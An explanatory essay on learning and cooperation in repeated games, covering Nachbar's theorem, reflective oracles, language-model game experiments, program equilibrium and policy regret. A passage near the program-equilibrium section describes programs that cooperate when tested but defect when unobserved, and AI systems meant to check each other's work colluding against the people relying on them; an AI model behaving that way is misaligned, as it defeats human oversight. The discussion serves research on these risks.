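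Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows how difficult this is. Suppose the players consider a set of ordinary policies that doesn't favour a particular equilibrium. The set treats both players alike and doesn't depend on the payoffs. If it contains a policy, it also contains the same policy with heads and tails swapped, and if it contains a randomising policy, it also contains a deterministic version. We would like the players to be able to predict each other whenever both use policies from the set, and each player to have a best response in the set. Nachbar proves that no beliefs achieve both in matching pennies, in rock-paper-scissors or in Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to meet but prefer different venues. If the players are impatient enough, the same is true of every game in which neither has a weakly dominant action. The prisoner's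 dilemma isn't such a game, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round.

In Nachbar's example, two players repeatedly play matching pennies, and each thinks that the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every round. Each gives all three policies some probability, and could learn to predict any of them. But none of the three is a best response, because none depends on what the player learns. The first player, who wins if the coins match, does better to play either side in the first round and then always play what the second player showed in that round. The second player should instead stick to the opposite of what the first player showed in the first round.

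Suppose both show heads in the first round. From then on she plays heads and he plays tails, so he wins every time. She has seen him show heads and then tails, which rules out both constant policies, so she is now certain that he is tossing a fair coin. She stays certain even after he shows tails a thousand times in a row. She has no reason to change, since both actions are equally good against a fair coin. If they show different sides in the first round, he ends up in this position instead.

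The general argument is similar. For any deterministic policy she might use in matching pennies, another policy beats it in every round. If her policy is a best response to her beliefs, she must be too sure that he won't use the policy that beats it to learn to predict him if he does. But any set of policies that contains hers and treats the players and the two sides of the coin alike also contains the one that beats it. In the abstract of the version published in 1997, Nachbar sums this up by saying that each player ends up using a policy the other had completely ruled out.

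Making the set larger doesn't help. If the set contains all policies that remember at most ten rounds, a player needs to remember more than ten rounds to tell them apart, so her best response lies outside the set. If it contains every policy, her best response is in the set, but she can't learn to predict her opponent. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the theorem to a more general condition on the variety of policies.

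In fictitious play, an old model of learning, each player believes that the other uses the same odds in every round, and plays a best response to the frequencies so far. But a player who does this isn't using the same odds in every round, so both players have the wrong model. In matching pennies, the frequencies of heads and tails still approach one half. In some larger games, play goes round in cycles that the players never notice, though an observer would spot them at once.

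Nachbar claims only that an open-minded prior doesn't guarantee that players will learn to predict one another, not that they will usually fail. Players do succeed if their beliefs form an equilibrium from the start. In the example, tossing a fair coin is a best response for a player who gives the two constant policies no probability. But starting with such beliefs assumes the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain.

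Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose a small random amount is added to each payoff in matching pennies before two players begin a long series of rounds. A Bayesian player randomises only if both actions look exactly equally good, which now has probability zero, so both players choose deterministically. If they could predict each other, whoever was about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly. Foster and Young show that in games like this, players almost never learn to predict each other or come close to equilibrium play. Harsanyi used small random changes in payoffs to explain why players appear to randomise. Here such changes have the opposite effect, because the players meet repeatedly with the same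 payoffs.

### Programs that can ask about themselves

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) completed the proof for the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied.

In this construction, the players' programs all query the same imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, instead of simulating each other. A typical query is whether program T, given input x, outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. T may also query the oracle, so some queries are about the oracle's own answers.

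The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. For example, a program could query the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, and then produce the other one. Any fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle names each output half the time, the program produces each output half the time, and neither answer is false. Randomizing also reconciles a player who copies her opponent with an opponent who always does the opposite, since both rules are satisfied if each player tosses a fair coin.

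The set consists of all the policies that a program can follow with the oracle's help, including those that an ordinary computer program could follow. It also includes best responses, because a program can use the oracle to find which action has the highest expected value under its beliefs. If two actions are tied, the oracle may choose between them at random, and either choice is optimal.

A player also needs a prior that covers the whole set. Wyeth and colleagues construct a single policy ζ that acts as a weighted mixture of all the others. For every policy π in the set there is a positive number c such that

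ζ(h) ≥ c × π(h)

for every sequence of actions h. A player who expects her opponents to follow ζ therefore has a grain of truth whichever policies in the set they actually use.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the set contains some policies that randomise but no deterministic version of them. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it requires payoffs that can be any real number. Here a program must be able to compute the payoffs, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions look exactly equally good.

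That influence is also the least plausible part of the solution. The players can reach the exact ties that a mixed equilibrium requires because they all consult the same oracle, whose answers already reflect one consistent account of how everyone behaves. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this shared oracle is hard to justify, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. Nachbar wanted to explain equilibrium without presupposing agreement among the players, but using a shared oracle means assuming much of that agreement.

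### Known and unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues can apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem if the players know which game they are repeating. With probability one, play then eventually stays close to an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up close to tossing fair coins, although a Bayesian never has to randomise.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough to guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. Leike and his co-authors describe two Bayesians playing matching pennies without knowing it. One follows a fixed sequence of moves and the other always shows the same side. Each one's prior gives a high probability to permanent disaster if she ever departs from her routine. Neither ever does, so neither finds out that the danger isn't real, and they never reach an equilibrium.

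Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were certain of that hypothesis, and then draws again. So it sometimes acts on a hypothesis it considers unlikely, and learns things that a Bayesian would have thought too risky to test. If every player uses Thompson sampling, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in any game that a program can compute. This holds even if the players don't know at first that anyone else exists.

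The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current situation. Even if one of its experiments does lasting damage, the agent can satisfy the theorem as long as it then does as well as it still can.

The policies in these theorems can be limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. To approximate the oracle, the program builds tables of answers to more and more questions. It checks each table by running the programs in question for a limited time, and goes back to change earlier answers if it gets stuck. It changes each answer only a finite number of times, but it can't determine which change is the last. A player who has to move by a deadline will therefore have an answer, but won't know how good it is. The theorems also don't specify how many rounds the players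 need. Leike and his co-authors call their result "purely theoretical", although they hope it will lead to practical methods.

### Language models as Bayesian players

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) avoids Nachbar's theorem by requiring only that players be able to learn the play that results when everyone optimises, rather than every policy in the set. Such learning is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

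Learning to predict one another remains impossible in some games where no player could profit from committing to a single action. We can test for this by comparing two payoffs for each player. The first is what she gets if she commits to her best single action and the other side plays a best response, with ties broken against her. The second is the lowest payoff her opponents can hold her to when she knows the probabilities of their actions and responds optimally. In Norman's impossible cases, the first payoff is lower than the second for every player. In matching pennies, for example, a player who commits to heads gets −1, but nobody can hold her below 0 if she knows her opponent's probabilities. Nachbar's theorem covers Battle of the Sexes, but that game is not one of Norman's cases, because a player who commits to her favourite venue gets the equilibrium she prefers.

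Enoch Kang's paper *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* extends Norman's approach to language models. Kang argues that a language model doesn't maximise expected utility but acts more like someone who draws a hypothesis about the opponent from her beliefs and plays a best response to it. This is Thompson sampling applied to opponents. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such an agent loses at most

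D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

compared with a best response to all of its beliefs, where pᵢ is the probability it gives to hypothesis i. If it is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives 10% to another, D is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, D is about 0.02. The loss therefore disappears as the agent becomes certain.

To ensure that the agent becomes certain of the truth, Kang assumes that it chooses among a finite set of hypotheses that includes the opponent's real policy. Kang also assumes that wrong hypotheses keep making noticeably different predictions about what actually happens, and that every policy in the set always gives every action at least some minimum probability. If the game also passes Norman's test, then with probability one the agents' play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

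These assumptions leave the hard part of the problem unsolved. If the opponent learns in the same way, he also has a menu of policies he considers possible for her, and his real policy depends on it. Her menu has to include that policy, and his has to include hers. Kang assumes that both menus meet this condition, known as a grain of truth, whereas Leike et al. had to construct menus that do.

The minimum probability also conflicts with best-responding. Since the opponent's real policy is on the menu, he must keep using every action with at least that probability forever. But once he is nearly certain of her policy, a best response will almost never use an action that is clearly worse. If both agents learn this way, the assumptions can therefore all hold only if each agent's actions stay equally good. Kang suggests adding small random mistakes in practice, which would probably preserve an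 approximate version of the theorem, with a loss that depends on the size of the mistakes.

### Five simulated games

Kang also ran simulations in which two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, played each other for 200 rounds. The games were Battle of the Sexes, a prisoner's dilemma, and three stylised economic games. In Promotions, two firms choose between regular prices, a discount and a price war. In Samaritan, one player decides whether to help another, who can work or shirk. In Lemons, a seller chooses a quality and a buyer decides whether to buy.

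The model used one of three methods: choosing an action directly, predicting the opponent's next move and responding to it, or sampling a hypothesis about the opponent's whole policy and testing its own options by simulating future rounds. The scores below are the percentage of rounds 161 to 180 in which both players' actions fitted an equilibrium, averaged over 20 matches. "Any" counts actions from either the one-round equilibrium or a cooperative one. "Named" counts only actions from a particular cooperative equilibrium described in the prompt.

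| Game | Direct, any | Predict next move, any | Sample and simulate, any | Predict next move, named | Sample and simulate, named | Sample and simulate, named, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92.5 | 98.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60.0 | 100 | 87.8 | 100 | 98.0 | 71.2 |
| Promotions | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 94.8 | 71.0 |
| Samaritan | 64.5 | 100 | 97.2 | 0 | 93.3 | 81.0 |
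| Lemons | 0 | 100 | 89.8 | 0 | 93.5 | 73.8 |

Predicting the next move was enough to reach some equilibrium in all five games. Keeping to a named equilibrium usually required simulating future rounds, which makes sense because cooperation in these games depends on the threat of later punishment. Models that chose their moves directly never kept to the named equilibrium when they knew the payoffs.

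The "any" scores for two of the games are less impressive than they look. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as successes, so two players choosing at random would score 50%. Random play would also score 50% in Battle of the Sexes.

The experiments don't really test the theorem's assumptions. In the trials with a named equilibrium, each agent's prompt included the instruction to "strongly expect the opponent to play" its part of that equilibrium. Since the opponent was a copy with a matching prompt, the experimenter had supplied much of the grain of truth. In the trials with unknown payoffs, the agents saw their own payoffs with random noise added and had to choose among possible payoff tables, which Kang constructed so that the true table was always included. None of the games resembled matching pennies. The scores also measure the agents' actions,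 not their beliefs, so they can't show whether the agents had learned to predict each other or had fallen into a stable habit. Matches between different models with no hint about the opponent would be a better test.

### What play never reveals

Even when these theorems apply, players learn to predict only what happens. Suppose the player who thought that her opponent would either stop cooperating in round 10 or never stop gives "never" a probability of 0.3. This is just below the threshold, so she defects in round 9, and both defect in every later round. In fact he would never have stopped, and cooperating would have been worth 15 to her instead of 9. She doesn't find this out, because both kinds of opponent respond to her defection in the same way. Her forecasts are perfect from round 10 on and the two players are in equilibrium, but she still gives "never" a probability of 0.3.

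She might also wonder whether he would forgive her if she cooperated again. Suppose she gives this a probability of x. If she defects forever, she gets 5 in total. If she tries cooperating once, she gets nothing in that round and then expects

0.8 × [15x + 5(1 − x)] = 4 + 8x.

Trying is worthwhile only if x is above 1/8. If she starts at 5%, she never tries, and nothing that happens afterwards will change her mind. Her choice is the best one given her beliefs, but those beliefs may be badly wrong.

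Leike and his co-authors regard this as unavoidable for agents that don't know their environment, since they can't learn about parts of it that they never encounter. But to compare policies, an agent needs to know how others would respond to the ones it hasn't tried. In the invented driverless-car example, a company whose cars always drive carefully could predict its 42-minute trips correctly for years without discovering that another policy would have cut them to 34 minutes.

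## What happens when each side responds to the other's policy?

A player who can't learn the other side's policy by watching might be able to read it. But if both sides can read and respond, each policy depends on the other. Suppose she cooperates with probability p and he with probability q. If each does whatever the other does, then p = q, and every value from 0 to 1 fits both rules. If she matches him but he does the opposite of what she does, both must cooperate with probability 1/2, as in the earlier example.

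Sometimes no pair of policies is consistent with how both sides respond, even if they can randomize. Suppose he matches her, while she cooperates for certain if q is at most 1/2 and defects for certain if it is higher. If both cooperate, she should defect under her rule, and if both defect, she should cooperate. Best responses often change abruptly like this, as the follower's did in Conitzer's game.

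### Programs that read each other

One solution is for each side to respond to the text of the other's policy, which is fixed before anyone acts. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that a "program" could also be a neural network's weights or a company's bylaws.

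*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares several programs for a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 (rather than the 5 of earlier examples) and the cooperator gets 0.

The simplest program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The program avoids circularity because it only compares the two texts, without predicting what the other program will do. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because the best response to a program that always defects is to defect.

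A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine that someone from another community writes a slightly different version of the program. The two versions then defect against each other, even if the difference has no effect on how they treat anyone else.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) offers a more robust approach, in which a program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. When two copies of the program meet, each seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on without end, so one might expect both to defect.

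Both copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems of arithmetic that can prove statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If S were provable, the program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Each copy therefore finds a proof and cooperates. A search through all possible proofs might never end, but the result also holds if the program only searches proofs up to some fixed, sufficiently large length.

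Duclaux and colleagues study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. It is the mirror image of the first program, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns any proof about the first program into an equally long proof about the second. Since two copies of the first program cooperate, two copies of the second must defect, even though the second sounds friendlier. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be self-consistent for either pair, but each pair reaches the outcome its programs try to prove.

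The same swap shows what happens when the two programs meet, which had been an open problem. They must take opposite actions. If the proof system proves only true statements, the first program never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so the first defects and the second cooperates.

Proofs may be impractical if the other program is a large neural network. Oesterheld's own program needs only to run its opponent. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but sooner or later one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. With ε = 0.05, this takes 20 programs on average, counting the first. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate. In terms of the earlier rules, the players no longer simply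 match each other. Now

p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p,

and the only solution is p = q = 1.

A program that always defects gets 4 when this opponent cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 + 3ε. Cooperating is therefore a best response as long as ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld proves that the simulating program and the proof-based one also cooperate with each other, although their methods have little in common. Players can therefore choose different robust programs without agreeing on a text beforehand.

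Simulation is harder with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, so if ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations tends to grow at each level. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which lets them agree on how deep the simulations will go.

### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem for program games, a result that describes every payoff the players can get in equilibrium. A set of payoffs is possible exactly when it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce it by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising. It must also give each player at least her minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. (The theorem restricts the available programs so that they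 always finish.)

In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is 1. Suppose her program always cooperates with his, his cooperates with hers 34% of the time, and each defects against any other program. She then gets 1.02 on average and he gets 3.66. She would get at most 1 by submitting any other program, so even this lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, and so are nearly all the arrangements in between.

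An observer who knows that the players are in a program equilibrium therefore still knows very little about what they will do. The equilibrium concept also gives the players little guidance on which program to submit. If each player submits the program for the equilibrium they prefer, neither program finds the text it checks for, and both defect.

Programs that simulate each other support a somewhat narrower range of equilibria. Cooper and colleagues recover essentially the whole folk theorem when the programs share random numbers, but prove that without shared random numbers such programs cannot achieve some of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

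### Partial views of a policy

People rarely see each other's complete policies, but their intentions can leak. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would respond to a leak by suing too. A firm that switches to suing then gains r − pε on average, so it should hold back if pε is above r. If suing is worth $1 million and being sued costs $20 million, a firm should hold back if the leak probability is above 5%.

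*Translucent Players* (2016) uses the same idea to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas. In Oesterheld's prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player's opponent will cooperate unless he detects that she has switched to defecting, in which case he will defect too. If he detects a switch with probability α, defecting is worth 4 − 3α to her and cooperating is worth 3, so she should cooperate if α is above 1/3.

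Unlike Aumann, Halpern and Pass don't hold the other players' choices fixed when they compare two actions. For them, a player who intends s is rational if, for every alternative s′,

u(s, what she expects now) ≥ u(s′, what she would expect if she switched to s′).

This allows many more strategies. Suppose every player is rational, believes that the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, believes that they believe the same about one another, and so on. The players can then use any strategy that survives repeated deletion of what Halpern and Pass call minimax-dominated strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst possible payoff. Cooperating survives because its best payoff is 3 and the worst payoff from defecting is 1.

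The test does rule out choices in some games. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. A player who names 1 receives 1, while a player who names any other number receives at least 1.5, so both players can rule out 1. By the same reasoning they can then rule out 2, and so on until only 10 is left.

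Unlike program equilibrium, Halpern and Pass's theory doesn't require the players to know one another's plans. But it allows almost any belief about how others would react, and doesn't provide a way to check whether that belief is true.

#### A signal of similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lets each agent see a single number that measures how different the two policies are. In its main example, each player's policy is to cooperate if the difference she observes is at most a threshold she chooses. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

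If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. Suppose she lowers hers to 1 − d, for some d up to 1/2. The gap is now d, so he sees a difference above his threshold with probability d, and she sees one above hers with probability 2d. In Oesterheld's game a player gets 3 whenever the other cooperates, plus 1 whenever she herself defects. Her average payoff is therefore

3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d.

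She defects more often, but she loses more from his reaction than she gains by defecting. Raising her threshold would be even worse, because she would lose some of his cooperation without ever defecting herself.

It is also an equilibrium for both players to choose 1/2, although they then cooperate only half the time, or for both to always defect. With a suitably designed measure of difference, the folk theorem again holds in full. But the paper also proves that in symmetric games like this one, if the measure satisfies some natural conditions, there is only one equilibrium that the players couldn't both improve on, and it gives them equal payoffs. That makes it easier for them to expect the same outcome.

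When the experimenters randomly initialized two neural networks and trained each to respond to the other, the networks usually ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

Any partial signal can fail if players find ways around it. If one side learns about the other's program only by testing it, for example, the program can cooperate in every test and defect whenever it can tell it isn't being tested. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can always change what their program does without changing what the other side sees, the possible outcomes in pure strategies are exactly the equilibria of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

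In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and more cooperation also emerged when successful programs spread through a population. They see this as a problem because, in their intended application, the players are AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, and cooperation means colluding against the people who rely on them.

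### Agents that predict themselves

An agent may also have evidence that it is similar to another agent without any special signal. It might know that they come from the same developer, or notice that they keep making the same choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around agents that use such evidence.

Their agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which specifies its own policy along with everything else. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe, and learns from both. With h for the history, a for its action and e for what it observes next, its forecast is

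ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a),

where the sum is over universes λ, and w is the probability that the agent gives to each. A causal theorist would use w(λ | h) instead. In this formula, the agent's own action counts as evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents are doing at the same moment. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these forecasts, which makes it an evidential decision theorist.

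A set of policies and beliefs is a subjective embedded equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- each agent's policy is a best response, in this evidential sense, to its own beliefs;
- each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities to everything that can actually happen when all the agents follow their policies.

In the approximate version, the probabilities in the second condition may be wrong by up to ε.

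Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually play an approximate equilibrium of this kind. More exactly, for any ε there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs for the rest of the game form such an equilibrium. The theorem covers games that repeat forever, with players who see every action and know their own payoffs. Each agent's prior must contain a grain of truth, which must cover its own policy as well as everyone else's. The prior must also give some probability to every possible history, so that the agent can work out what an action would be evidence for even if it never takes that action. Meulemans and colleagues construct priors with a grain of truth, partly with reflective oracles.

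In one of their examples, two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are identical. This version uses Oesterheld's payoffs and invented probabilities. Each agent initially assigns a 10% probability to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as a separate draw from the same prior. If c is its current probability that the other is a copy, cooperating directly lowers its payoff by 1 but raises the expected payoff from the other's action by 3c, so it should cooperate if c is above 1/3.

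Both agents start by defecting. Copies always make the same move, while unrelated agents often don't, so each matching round raises c. Suppose each of the first few rounds of mutual defection rules out half of the remaining policies in the prior. Then c rises from 10% to 18%, 31% and 47% over three rounds, and both agents cooperate from then on.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If a quarter of the policies in the prior would defect forever against a defector, c never rises above 31% and both agents always defect. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting value of c because a universe with two copies of one agent is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

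#### The causal objection

In every universe these agents consider, the players' actions are independent given the past. Her choice therefore can't affect his, and she gets 1 more by defecting whatever he does. A causal theorist will say that cooperating here is like refusing to pet the kitten for fear of the parasite.

The arithmetic is the same whether the players are translucent or the other player is likely to be a copy, and the threshold is 1/3 in both cases. If her plan leaks, her defection would cause the other player's, so a causal theorist agrees that she should cooperate. The causal theorist disagrees if the other player is merely likely to be a copy, because her defection would then be only a sign of his.

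Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the link is informational rather than causal. They defend using it on the grounds that it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent an intervention. Neither reason answers the objection. Even so, a causal theorist would advise someone writing a program that will play against its own copy to make the program cooperate.

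A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't require the agents to be similar. Suppose two strangers each believe that the other will cooperate exactly when they do. Both cooperate, so neither sees evidence against this belief, and they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium. Yet if the belief is false, either could gain by defecting. This is the earlier difficulty about beliefs that are never tested, but it now affects beliefs about the other player's move in the same round as well as his later reactions. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter "embedded equilibrium", in which all agents judge untested actions by the same agreed set of possible universes. The strangers would then need a good reason to include universes in which their choices are linked.

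### The race to commit first

Being able to read the other side's policy can be a disadvantage. In the earlier game of chicken, if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1, and a crash gives each −10. Suppose one program always goes straight, while another reads its opponent's policy, predicts its move and plays a best response. The second program correctly predicts that the first will go straight, so it swerves and gets −1, while the first gets 1.

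An agent that expects this has a reason to commit before it looks at the other agent's policy, and before the other agent commits. This is known as a commitment race. Choosing which program to submit becomes another game of chicken, which can end in the same crash as before, with both agents committed to going straight. The race depends on how much each agent thinks about the other before settling its policy, so it needn't take place in real time.

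One proposal is that both programs first try to agree on a joint plan. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average payoff of 0. For this to work, both drivers must see the same toss, and each must be able to see that the other's program will follow the result. They must also agree that equal chances are fair, which is less obvious if one driver has more to lose from swerving.

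A second proposal, which goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is meant for players who disagree about fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If he rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If he rejects every offer below $5, he gets nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks that offering him $4 is fair. If he accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this will offer him almost nothing.

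Instead, he accepts a low offer just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making it. If she offers x, she keeps 10 − x when he accepts, so his probability of accepting should be slightly below

5 / (10 − x).

If she offers $4, she keeps $6 when he accepts, so she averages less than the $5 she would get from an even split if he accepts less than 5/6 of the time, or about 83%. If he accepts 80% of the time, she averages $4.80 and he averages $3.20. For an offer of $1, he should accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

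The same method works in chicken. If the fair average is 0 and the other driver has committed to going straight, the agent can swerve 90% of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so he would have done better to accept the coin. The agent averages −1.9, which is worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving but far better than the −10 she would get by never swerving.

Rejecting $4 is never a best response to an offer of $4. The responder is a leader committing to a mixed strategy, and his policy benefits him only if proposers know or can predict it before they make their offers. Some proposers may offer $4 whatever his policy is. Suppose a fraction f do, and the rest respond to his policy. If he accepts every offer of $4 or more, he gets $4, because every proposer then offers $4. The probabilistic policy gives him about 5(1 − f) + 3.33f dollars on average, which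 is more than $4 if f is below 60%.

If the two sides disagree slightly about what is fair, most deals still go through, and the number that fail depends on the size of the disagreement. The responder needs to know what the proposer stands to gain to calculate the right probability. Nothing stops a proposer from adopting a policy of punishing responders whose idea of fairness is too far from her own, and the players would then be racing to commit to a standard of fairness.

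People who build agents for different owners could try to prevent this by agreeing on a standard before they deploy them. Even then, agents may reject fair offers if their beliefs differ. Suppose both agents think an equal split is fair, but the responder wrongly believes that there is $12 to divide instead of $10. An offer of $5 then looks to him like an attempt to keep $7, so he accepts it slightly less than 6/7 of the time.

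## Can trial and error find a good policy?

An agent that can't read the other side's policy and has no prior it trusts can still try things and do more of whatever works. Whether this leads to a good policy depends on what the agent compares its results with.

Suppose she plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with all rounds counting equally and the original payoff of 5 (not 4) for a lone defector. If she always cooperates, she gets 3 a round. He cooperates every time, so in hindsight, defecting against those same moves would have given her 5 a round. If she always defects, she gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. He defects in all the later rounds, and cooperating against those defections would have given her 0, so she seems to have nothing to regret. Yet she gets only about a third of what she would have got by always cooperating.

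The first comparison is external regret, which holds the opponent's actual moves constant. The second is policy regret, which counts how he would have reacted. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be her payoff in round t, which may depend on everything she has done so far. Then

external regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ),

policy regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

| Policy against tit-for-tat | Payoff per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
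|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | about 1 | 0 | about 2 |

A no-regret algorithm's total external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Some algorithms achieve this against any opponent. If nothing reacts to the agent, as with the weather, the two measures are equal and a no-regret algorithm works as intended.

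Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* because they found external regret hard to interpret when the opponent reacts. External regret compares the agent with someone who plays different moves while the opponent still responds to the agent's original ones. Arora et al. also point out that an algorithm can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad. Always defecting does this, because it ensures that cooperating would never have done better.

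### When low policy regret is possible

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose there are two actions, and the opponent knows which one the algorithm is more likely to take first. If the algorithm takes that action, the opponent inflicts the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the algorithm does. This happens at least half the time, and the algorithm would have avoided any loss by always playing the other action. Its external regret is still zero, because after the first round all actions are equally bad.

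An algorithm can achieve low policy regret if the opponent reacts only to a fixed number m of recent actions. Arora and colleagues do this by repeating each chosen action for a whole batch of rounds and learning only from the batch's average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating in any single round, but over a batch of 100 rounds, cooperating averages at least 2.97 per round and defecting at most 1.04. An ordinary no-regret algorithm that treats each batch as one round will therefore learn to cooperate.

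If R(n) is the algorithm's external regret over n rounds, its policy regret over T rounds with batches of length τ is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term covers the rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch. Longer batches reduce it but leave fewer batches to learn from. With the best batch length, a typical algorithm whose external regret grows like T^(1/2) has policy regret that grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this gives a policy regret of 10,000, compared with an external regret of 1,000.

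An opponent who never forgives a defection violates the memory condition. The agent can't find out what defecting does without losing the opponent's cooperation for good.

An agent can have zero policy regret and still do badly, because policy regret compares its results only with those of fixed actions. Both fixed actions in Death in Damascus are worth 0, so a man who always dies has no policy regret, although tossing a fair coin would be worth 5. To learn this, he would have to include the coin among the options he compares.

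### When the two measures conflict

An agent with low policy regret can still have high external regret, as the cooperator in the table shows. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, go further and state that in some settings no sequence of actions does well by both measures. In their example, a player whose previous two actions were the same gets 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the two differed, she gets 0 whatever she does. Always repeating one action has no policy regret, but an external regret of 1/2 a round. The example doesn't quite establish the claim, because a player who repeats the pattern a, a, b, b does well by both measures. She also averages 1/2, and either fixed action would have averaged only 3/8 against that history.

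*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) gives a clearer example. An email provider has two spam filters, and senders adjust their emails slightly to get past whichever filter is in use. The table shows how often each filter makes a mistake.

| | Emails adjusted to filter 1 | Emails adjusted to filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 20% | 90% |
| Filter 2 | 5% | 25% |

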